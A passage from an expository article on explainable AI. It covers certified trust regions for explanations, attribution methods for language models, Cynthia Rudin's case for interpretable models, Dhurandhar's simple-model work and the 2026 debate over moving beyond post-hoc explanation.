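where g(x) is the model's output and e(x) is the output that the explanation, computed for the original input x₀, predicts for x. The user sets a threshold θ, such as 0.75. The method then looks for the largest w such that

fidelity(x) ≥ θ for every x whose features all lie within w of their values in x₀

These inputs form a box around x₀, which the group calls a trust region, and w is its half-width.

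The simplest of their artificial tests has one feature. The input to explain is x₀ = 0, the model's output near it is x, and the explanation predicts 0.75x. Fidelity is therefore 1 − 0.25|x|, which drops to 0.75 when x is 1 or −1, so the correct half-width is 1. The program doesn't know these formulas and has to find the edge by querying. Dhurandhar and colleagues have it double the box after a success and shrink it after a failure, and it queries only the part of each box that it hasn't already certified. A run might go as follows, with an invented starting width and invented samples:

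| Half-width tried | Distances from x₀ queried | Lowest fidelity found | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 to 0.4 | 0.90 | Certified |
| 0.8 | 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.80 | Certified |
| 1.6 | 0.8 to 1.6 | 0.61, at 1.56 | Rejected |
| 1.18 | 0.8 to 1.18 | 0.71, at 1.16 | Rejected |
| 0.98 | 0.8 to 0.98 | 0.76 | Certified |

After a rejection, the program sets the next half-width midway between the last certified one and the failing sample. For example, if 0.8 was certified and 1.6 was rejected because of a failing sample at 1.56, the next half-width is 1.18. The program keeps narrowing the gap for a fixed number of rounds (ten in the experiments) and returns the largest box it has certified.

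With more features the errors add up, and in this test the correct half-width is 1 divided by the number of features, or 0.0001 for 10,000 features. Failures also become harder to find, because they lie in the corners of the box. Sampling evenly was good enough for up to about 100 features. For the largest problems the group preferred an adaptive strategy, which samples around random centres, keeps the half of them with the lowest fidelity and samples more heavily there.

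### What the guarantee says

No finite number of queries can check every point in a box, so the guarantee is a probability. If the program samples evenly, then

P(the lowest fidelity found is within ε of the true lowest) ≥ 1 − exp(−Q · F)

Here Q is the number of queries and F is the share of the region where fidelity is within ε of its true lowest value. Each query misses that part of the region with probability 1 − F, so all of them miss it with probability (1 − F)^Q, which is at most exp(−Q · F). If the part makes up 1% of the region, 100 queries find it with at least 63% probability, and 1,000 queries almost certainly do. If it makes up 0.01%, the bound for 1,000 queries is only about 10%. So when an explanation fails the threshold by more than ε somewhere in the box, the chance of certifying the box by mistake is at most exp(−Q · F). This guarantee does not cover smaller failures.

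Nobody knows F, so Dhurandhar and colleagues estimate it from the fidelities the program has already sampled. A small pocket of failure that no query has hit will hardly affect that estimate, and their own figures suggest that this matters. In a test with ten features, where the correct half-width was 0.1, a strategy that samples around random centres without adapting certified boxes with an average half-width of 0.117, using up to 10,000 queries per region. At the worst corners of a box that size, fidelity is about 0.71. That misses the threshold of 0.75 by four times the margin ε of 0.01, yet the estimated probability, rounded to three decimals, was 1.000. The inequality is sound, but a bank that quoted the estimated probability to a regulator would be claiming too much. Dhurandhar and colleagues acknowledge that the half-widths can be wrong in a particular case and can vary from run to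 run, and they suggest averaging several runs or using more queries.

Certification can also take many queries. With 1,000 queries per region and ten regions, one certificate can take 10,000, twice what LIME uses by default to produce the explanation. In the test with 10,000 features and 10,000 queries per region, uniform sampling took about 5 seconds and the adaptive strategy took 88 seconds, while a general-purpose optimiser adapted to the same job took 73 minutes. However, the model in that test was a simple formula, and certifying explanations of a commercial model could also mean paying for each query.

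The group hopes to offset the queries that certification takes by reusing explanations. On FICO's credit data, they covered the whole dataset by explaining about a tenth of the applicants, with less than 20% of the queries LIME would have needed. But they counted an applicant as covered if the top 60% of that person's features, as ranked by LIME, lay inside the box, even if the rest did not. When they required 80%, the boxes covered almost nobody besides the applicants they were built for. They also left out applicants whose LIME explanation failed the threshold on their own data. The reused explanations met the threshold on average, but an applicant with some features outside the box has no certificate.

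### What a certificate leaves open

A certificate covers only the agreement between the explanation and the model's outputs, and that agreement can be loose. With a fidelity threshold of 0.75, the model may put an applicant's probability of default at 0.6 while the explanation predicts 0.4. The fidelity is 0.8, so the explanation passes, but a bank that refuses applicants above 0.5 would refuse this applicant based on the model's output and accept them based on the explanation's.

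A large trust region doesn't guarantee an informative explanation either. Dhurandhar and colleagues point out that an explanation can be a constant, in which case their problem becomes the familiar one of testing whether a model's output stays steady. The explanation "The risk is always 0.9" would therefore have a large trust region wherever the model's output hardly changes, but the applicant wouldn't learn from it why the model gave that score.

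The certificate also doesn't show that the explanation matches the model's internal computation. For one applicant in the credit data, LIME's explanation had a fidelity of 0.87 and gave most weight to the average age of the accounts and the number of satisfactory ones. SHAP's explanation of the same prediction, which relied mainly on an external risk estimate, fitted that applicant more closely but held over a smaller region. Both explanations passed the threshold for that applicant, but they would give the applicant quite different ideas of what mattered. In the LINEX paper, the group even considers it desirable for two models with identical outputs to get identical explanations, however differently they compute those outputs.

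The model itself may also be wrong or unfair. If a bank's network gives low scores to everyone from one district, an explanation that accurately reproduces those scores will still pass certification. The certificate helps a loan officer decide whether an explanation applies to the next case, but not whether to follow the model's recommendation.

### Explaining language models

Language models add two complications, since their output is text rather than a number and their input can run to many pages. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* presents MExGen, a method for scoring the parts of a prompt. MExGen turns the output into a number by measuring, for example, how probable the original answer remains after the prompt is changed. If a provider supplies only text, MExGen can instead measure how similar the new answer is to the original.

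MExGen handles long inputs by scoring large pieces of text first, then smaller ones. If a model labels a loan file "high risk", MExGen first scores whole sentences. Removing the sentence about missed payments might make that label much less likely. MExGen then splits that sentence into phrases or words and scores those, which takes far fewer queries than testing every word in the file. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) applies this procedure to three small open models that answer questions about short passages, and compares the resulting attributions with the explanations the models generate for their own answers. It runs MExGen through *ICX360* (2025), a software toolkit for explaining language models. Dhurandhar tested the toolkit and gave feedback but did not co-author it.

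Monteiro Paes and colleagues evaluated MExGen on summarisation and question answering, using automated tests and human participants. They found its scores more faithful to the model than the available alternatives, including the model's own explanations. This is useful because a model's own explanation is the easiest to get and can sound convincing even when it is false. But the automated tests remove the parts of the prompt that an explanation ranks highest and measure how much the output changes. MExGen computes its scores in much the same way, so the tests favour it somewhat. The human judgments are also limited, because people can't see what influenced the model.

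Many models now write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and scoring each part of the prompt doesn't show how later steps depend on earlier ones. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) presents AttriCoT, a method that intervenes on earlier steps and measures the change in the log probability of a later step or of the answer. If a step has a probability of 0.8 with an earlier one in place and 0.2 without it, the log probability falls by about 1.4, a strong influence. AttriCoT fits a causal model to many such measurements, and the number of model runs it needs grows linearly with the number of steps. It produces a table of which steps influence which, so a reader can see whether the answer depends on the stated reasoning. However, the table covers only the written text, and a model could still do much of its reasoning in internal computations that never appear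 in the chain.

Looking for those computations requires examining the model's internals. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) introduces CircuitLasso, which records the activity of features in each layer and uses sparse regression to find the few in one layer that best predict those in the next. In one comparison of three methods, the linear version of CircuitLasso reported the fewest false connections, but all three methods erred mostly by missing real ones.

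## Rudin's objection and the 2026 call to move beyond explainable AI

Methods for measuring and repairing explanations apply only after someone has decided to use a black-box model. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin of Duke University argues that courts, hospitals and lenders should use directly interpretable models instead.

Rudin argues that if an explanation matched the model completely, the bank could use the explanation instead of the model. Any other explanation is wrong in some cases. One that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong for one applicant in ten, and the loan officer doesn't know which one. She concludes that the officer can't trust the explanation, and so can't trust the model either.

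An explanation that predicts a model's outputs well can still misdescribe how the model works. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to estimate how likely someone is to be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that race mattered in their model, and alleged that COMPAS depends on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not use race at all. Race correlates with age and criminal history in the data, so a proxy model that uses race can approximate the scores fairly well while giving a defendant a false explanation. She prefers to call such results "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations.

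Rudin calls the usual defence of black boxes, that they predict better, a myth for structured data with meaningful features, such as income or the number of past arrests. In a project on New York's electrical grid, the algorithms she compared differed in performance by at most 1%, while interpreting the results let the team correct the data and improve its predictions significantly. On data from Broward County, Florida, three rules did about as well as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 inputs. The rules predict an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three.

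She argues that such models exist because finite, noisy data usually allow many models to predict about equally well. If this set of good models is large, it probably contains a simple one. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) develops the idea and concludes that anyone who suspects noise in a dataset can expect simpler models to perform well. By the same reasoning, simple models should have more trouble where there is little noise, as in recognising objects in clear photographs. Rudin accepts that deep learning has major advantages there. Her answer is a neural network that classifies a bird by comparing parts of the picture with typical heads or feathers from its training images, at roughly the accuracy of an ordinary network.

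Rudin concedes that interpretable models take more expertise and computation to build, and that companies find it hard to profit from a model anyone can copy. She therefore suggests a rule against using a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker rule would only require organisations that introduce black boxes to report the accuracy of interpretable alternatives.

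### The FICO challenge as a test

The FICO credit challenge, in which IBM's two-rule model earned the top score, is one of Rudin's main examples. By her account, the organisers told entrants to build a black box and explain it afterwards, but interpretable models performed just as well on the data. Her team at Duke ignored the premise and submitted an additive model, which sums a separate contribution from each feature. It won the FICO Recognition Prize. When FICO announced the winners, it described the task more neutrally, as building models with both high accuracy and explainability. It presented the results as proof that complex algorithms can be explainable, even though the winning entry consisted of two short rules.

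The extreme simplicity of IBM's rules lowered their accuracy by about two percentage points compared with the best model of any kind. Rudin reports no such loss for interpretable models in general. The challenge supports her on credit scoring, though it is a single dataset. Lenders might still resist interpretable models. *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018), the Duke team's paper, argues that consumers would benefit from such models but admits that creating one is "not usually desirable from a business perspective".

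### Dhurandhar's own simple models

Dhurandhar has worked on simple models for almost as long as on explanations. *Improving Simple Models with Confidence Profiles* (Dhurandhar, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2018) introduced ProfWeight, the method behind the improved decision tree at the chip maker. ProfWeight attaches a small classifier, called a probe, to each of several layers of a trained neural network. An example is easy if even the early probes assign high confidence to its correct class. The method averages these confidences, skipping probes less accurate than the simple model, and weights the example by that average when retraining the tree. With made-up numbers, a wafer with confidences of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 gets a weight of 0.8, while one with 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 gets 0.3. This weighting focuses training on the examples the tree has some chance of classifying correctly.

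The factory data covered about 100,000 wafers with 5,104 measurements each. The neural network was 91.2% accurate, and an ordinary decision tree was 74.3% accurate. ProfWeight raised the tree's accuracy to 87.3%, while distillation, which trains the simple model to imitate the network's outputs, raised it to only 75.6%.

The ordinary tree behind the 17-point gap on structured data came from CART, an algorithm from 1984. Rudin objects to comparisons that use CART to represent interpretable models, so the gap is weaker evidence against her claim about accuracy than it first appears. ProfWeight's result supports her objection, because better training closed about three-quarters of the gap without changing the type of model. The improved tree also avoids her dilemma as long as the factory uses the tree itself to make predictions. The network only helped train it, so there is no second model for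 the tree to misrepresent.

*Enhancing Simple Models by Exploiting What They Already Know* (Dhurandhar, Shanmugam and Luss, 2019) extended the approach to other teacher models, such as random forests, and also took account of which examples are hard for the simple model. In a couple of cases the simple model came close to the complex one. *Learning Global Transparent Models Consistent with Local Contrastive Explanations* (Pedapati, Balakrishnan, Dhurandhar and colleagues, 2020) introduced a method that turns a black box's contrastive explanations into yes-or-no features and trains a transparent model on those features alone. The resulting models performed nearly as well as ones trained on the original data. Rudin's objection applies if a bank uses such a model to explain a black box that still makes the decisions, but not if the transparent model replaces the black box.

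A more ambitious attempt replaces the ordinary neural network. Puri, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2025), in *CoFrNets*, a paper that first appeared in 2021, built networks from continued fractions:

f(x) = a₀ + 1 / (a₁ + 1 / (a₂ + …))

Each aₖ is a weighted sum of the input features. If a₀, a₁ and a₂ are 0.2, 2 and 4 for some applicant, the output is 0.2 + 1/(2 + 1/4), or about 0.64. The group calls each fraction a ladder. In the simplest version, every ladder handles one feature, so people can plot each feature's effect. The most accurate version, CoFrNet-DL, adds as many as 50 ladders that each take in all the features.

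| Dataset | CoFrNet-DL | Best of five other interpretable models | Leading black-box model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waveform (tabular) | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Magic (tabular) | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Credit card (tabular) | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| CIFAR10 (images) | 0.87 | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| Sentiment (text) | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.96 |
| Quora (text) | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.94 |

These accuracies fit Rudin's distinction well. Interpretable models come within three points of the black box on tables of meaningful features, but most fall far behind it on images and text.

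CoFrNet-DL does much better on images and text, but it is interpretable only in a loose sense, because nobody can read 50 interacting ladders directly. Puri and colleagues instead derive feature scores from the model's formula or use mathematical software to expand it into a power series. Taking the scores from the formula rather than a proxy is a real advantage over LIME, but the reader still gets a feature attribution. The version that people can plot feature by feature scored only 0.38 on CIFAR10. *CoFrGeNet* (2026) applies the design to language models, replacing a Transformer's attention and feed-forward components with continued fractions, but the resulting model is probably no easier to read as a whole.

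### How close Dhurandhar comes to answering Rudin

The nearest thing to a reply in Dhurandhar's work is a paper that mostly agrees with Rudin. Wei, Nair and colleagues (2022), in *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning*, with Dhurandhar as third author, cite her argument that a post-hoc explanation leaves a gap, so that an unusual case can look harmless and still do damage. They set out to put numbers on the safety benefit of interpretable models. Given a new model f and a trusted reference model f₀, they look for the largest disagreement between the two:

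maximise D(f(x), f₀(x)) over every x in C

where D measures the difference between the outputs and C is meant to contain every input the model might conceivably meet, however unlikely.

If both models are decision trees, each has a constant output within a leaf, so the program only has to compare overlapping leaves. Two trees with ten leaves each have at most 100 such pairs, and the result is exact. For additive models, the program can search one feature at a time. With a black box, the program can only query the model, and the guarantee is weaker. But interpretability isn't essential to every such check, since Wei and colleagues also got useful bounds for random forests, which people can't read.

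In their mortgage example, the reference tree gave a low chance of approval to applicants whose debt payments exceeded 52% of income. The new model disagreed with the tree most about applicants in this group who had asked for preapproval, because it gave that request a lot of weight. An expert might side with the tree here, but in another part of the data the new model made sensible distinctions that the tree had missed. A large disagreement is therefore worth investigating but doesn't prove the new model is dangerous.

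The two researchers still disagree about what to do with the black boxes that remain in use. Rudin wants them out of high-stakes decisions, while Dhurandhar's group keeps improving explanations of them. Certified trust regions partly address her complaint that nobody knows which tenth of the explanations is wrong, because they estimate where an explanation's predictions stay close to the model's. They don't address the COMPAS problem, in which a proxy matches the model's outputs for the wrong reasons. The group's demonstration of trust regions on FICO's credit data is also awkward, because a lender with those data could use IBM's own two rules and would have little need for the certificate.

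Rudin doesn't think contrastive explanations suffice either. A refused loan applicant might qualify by cutting debt by $5,000 and raising savings by half, or by finding a job that pays $500 more a week. The useful explanation is the one that is easier for that person to act on, and the lender usually doesn't know which that is. CEM has the same weakness, since it minimises the change in the features rather than the applicant's effort. Rudin's alternative is a model made of rules such as "refuse if there is a recent delinquency and a high share of delinquent accounts". Even if the model has hundreds of rules, a refused applicant needs to see only one that applies. The work she cites on such models includes BRCG, an IBM method that is also in Dhurandhar's toolkit.

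### Beyond Explainable AI

In February 2026 Dhurandhar signed a paper that is more critical of explanations than his earlier work. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed et al., 2026) calls for a "paradigm shift" away from explainable AI. The lead author, Saleh Afroogh, thanks Rudin for comments. The paper has 49 authors, including Dhurandhar's IBM colleague Kush Varshney, so it is poor evidence of what any one of them thinks about a particular point.

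The paper's argument is narrower than its title suggests, because it concerns post-hoc explanations of complex models that are meant to win or calibrate users' trust. Afroogh and colleagues exclude directly interpretable models and accept that explanation tools help developers with debugging, as Bhatt and colleagues also found in interviews in 2019. They also want systems adapted to different users and criticise XAI for seeking universal explanations. That criticism doesn't fit Dhurandhar, whose toolkit paper rejected universal explanations in its title.

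Much of their evidence concerns over-reliance. They cite studies in which people trusted empty placebo explanations about as much as real ones, and in which explanations of language models' answers increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. But they also count reduced trust as evidence against XAI. As they acknowledge at one point, if the aim is calibrated trust, a fall in trust is a success whenever the system is wrong.

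Their most striking figure comes from a trial with 457 clinicians, in which a biased AI model with explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy by 9.1 percentage points. According to The Hospitalist, the researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see explanations with the AI's predictions and 231 to see predictions alone, and everyone assessed nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure. Accuracy without AI was around 73%, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Inside Precision Medicine's *Clinicians Struggle to Spot Biases in AI Diagnostic Model Despite Explanatory Data* reports that an unbiased model raised accuracy by 2.9 points without explanations and 4.4 points with them. Healthcare Dive reports that accuracy fell with the biased model and that explanations didn't significantly help. The trial therefore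 shows that explanations failed to protect clinicians from the biased model, but not that the explanations themselves caused the 9.1-point drop.

Other medical experiments also suggest that explanations often make little difference. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy unaided, 87.7% with AI predictions, and 88.5% with both predictions and explanations. The gain from adding explanations was not significant. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, AI advice with simple explanations influenced 86 intensive care doctors no more than the advice alone. How useful the doctors said the explanations were didn't correlate with whether the explanations changed their prescriptions. The review does include a good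 result for counterfactual explanations, which beat LIME and LRP on understanding, trust and satisfaction among 118 non-experts, although higher trust is not necessarily better calibrated.

### The proxy-model paradox

Afroogh and colleagues also argue that XAI contradicts itself. Suppose a proxy model M₂ explains a black box M₁. If M₂ matches M₁ completely and faithfully, M₁ is interpretable and needs no proxy. This is Rudin's dilemma again. If M₂ matches only partly, they say, the relation between the two models stays opaque, so a third model M₃ has to explain it. The same problem then arises for M₃, and so on without end. They compare this to Russell's paradox about the set of all sets that don't contain themselves, but their argument is an infinite regress and involves no self-reference. It depends on the claim that a partial explanation needs another model to explain it.

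That claim is false. To use a partial explanation safely, a bank needs to know how wrong the explanation can be. It can measure this by running M₁ and M₂ on the same inputs and comparing the results. Trust regions do this with a probabilistic guarantee, and Wei and colleagues do it exactly for two decision trees. Neither method requires an M₃. If the measurement is poor, the bank can improve it by running more queries, without another explanation.

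The other half of the argument also has a gap, because matching a neural network completely doesn't make a model interpretable. An exact copy would be just as unreadable. An explanation can also be entirely true of one decision without replacing the model, like the single rule that Rudin would show a refused applicant.

Contrastive explanations avoid the paradox because they don't need a proxy. If CEM reports that $3,000 more in savings would have led to approval, the bank can confirm this with one query to the original model. CEM's optional autoencoder is a second model, but it doesn't imitate the classifier. The paradox is therefore a good reason to be cautious about proxies whose errors nobody has measured, but not a reason to give up post-hoc explanation.

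### Verification in place of explanation

Afroogh and colleagues make four proposals. The main one, Interactive AI, would have qualified experts test and certify a system's outputs, so that the public could rely on them the way patients take a prescribed drug without knowing how it works. AI Epistemology would establish when a system's output counts as knowledge. User-Sensible AI would adapt systems to particular groups, usually through a professional. Model-Centered Interpretability would keep tools such as LIME and SHAP for developers but stop presenting their results as reasons for real-world decisions.

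Testing a system's performance is better evidence of reliability than a plausible explanation. But in lending, a bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so experts can't check many refusals against outcomes. A refused applicant also can't learn from a certificate what to change or contest. Afroogh and colleagues themselves warn that expert review could be slow and biased, and that powerful interests could capture it.

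In *Position* (2026), Moshkovitz, Srinivas and eight colleagues, including Rudin, draw a different conclusion from similar complaints. They ask the field to put definitions and evaluation ahead of new methods, but explicitly don't call for a pause. They used a language model to classify 617 papers from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. By its classification, 77% proposed new methods, while only 11% formally defined what an explanation should achieve and 11% included a user study. The model agreed with the researchers on 88% of the 25 answers they checked. They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners. About three-quarters had found explanation methods at least moderately helpful, but 44% said that not knowing how to check an explanation's quality was a challenge.

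Dhurandhar's δ-interpretability is the kind of definition Moshkovitz and colleagues ask for, since it specifies a recipient and a task. But it leaves out faithfulness, which they consider necessary in most cases. They still prefer interpretable models where feasible, but add that nobody knows how to build a language model that is interpretable by design, and that post-hoc methods are often the only tools available. Rudin has therefore endorsed the study of post-hoc explanations of language models, the subject of much of Dhurandhar's recent work.
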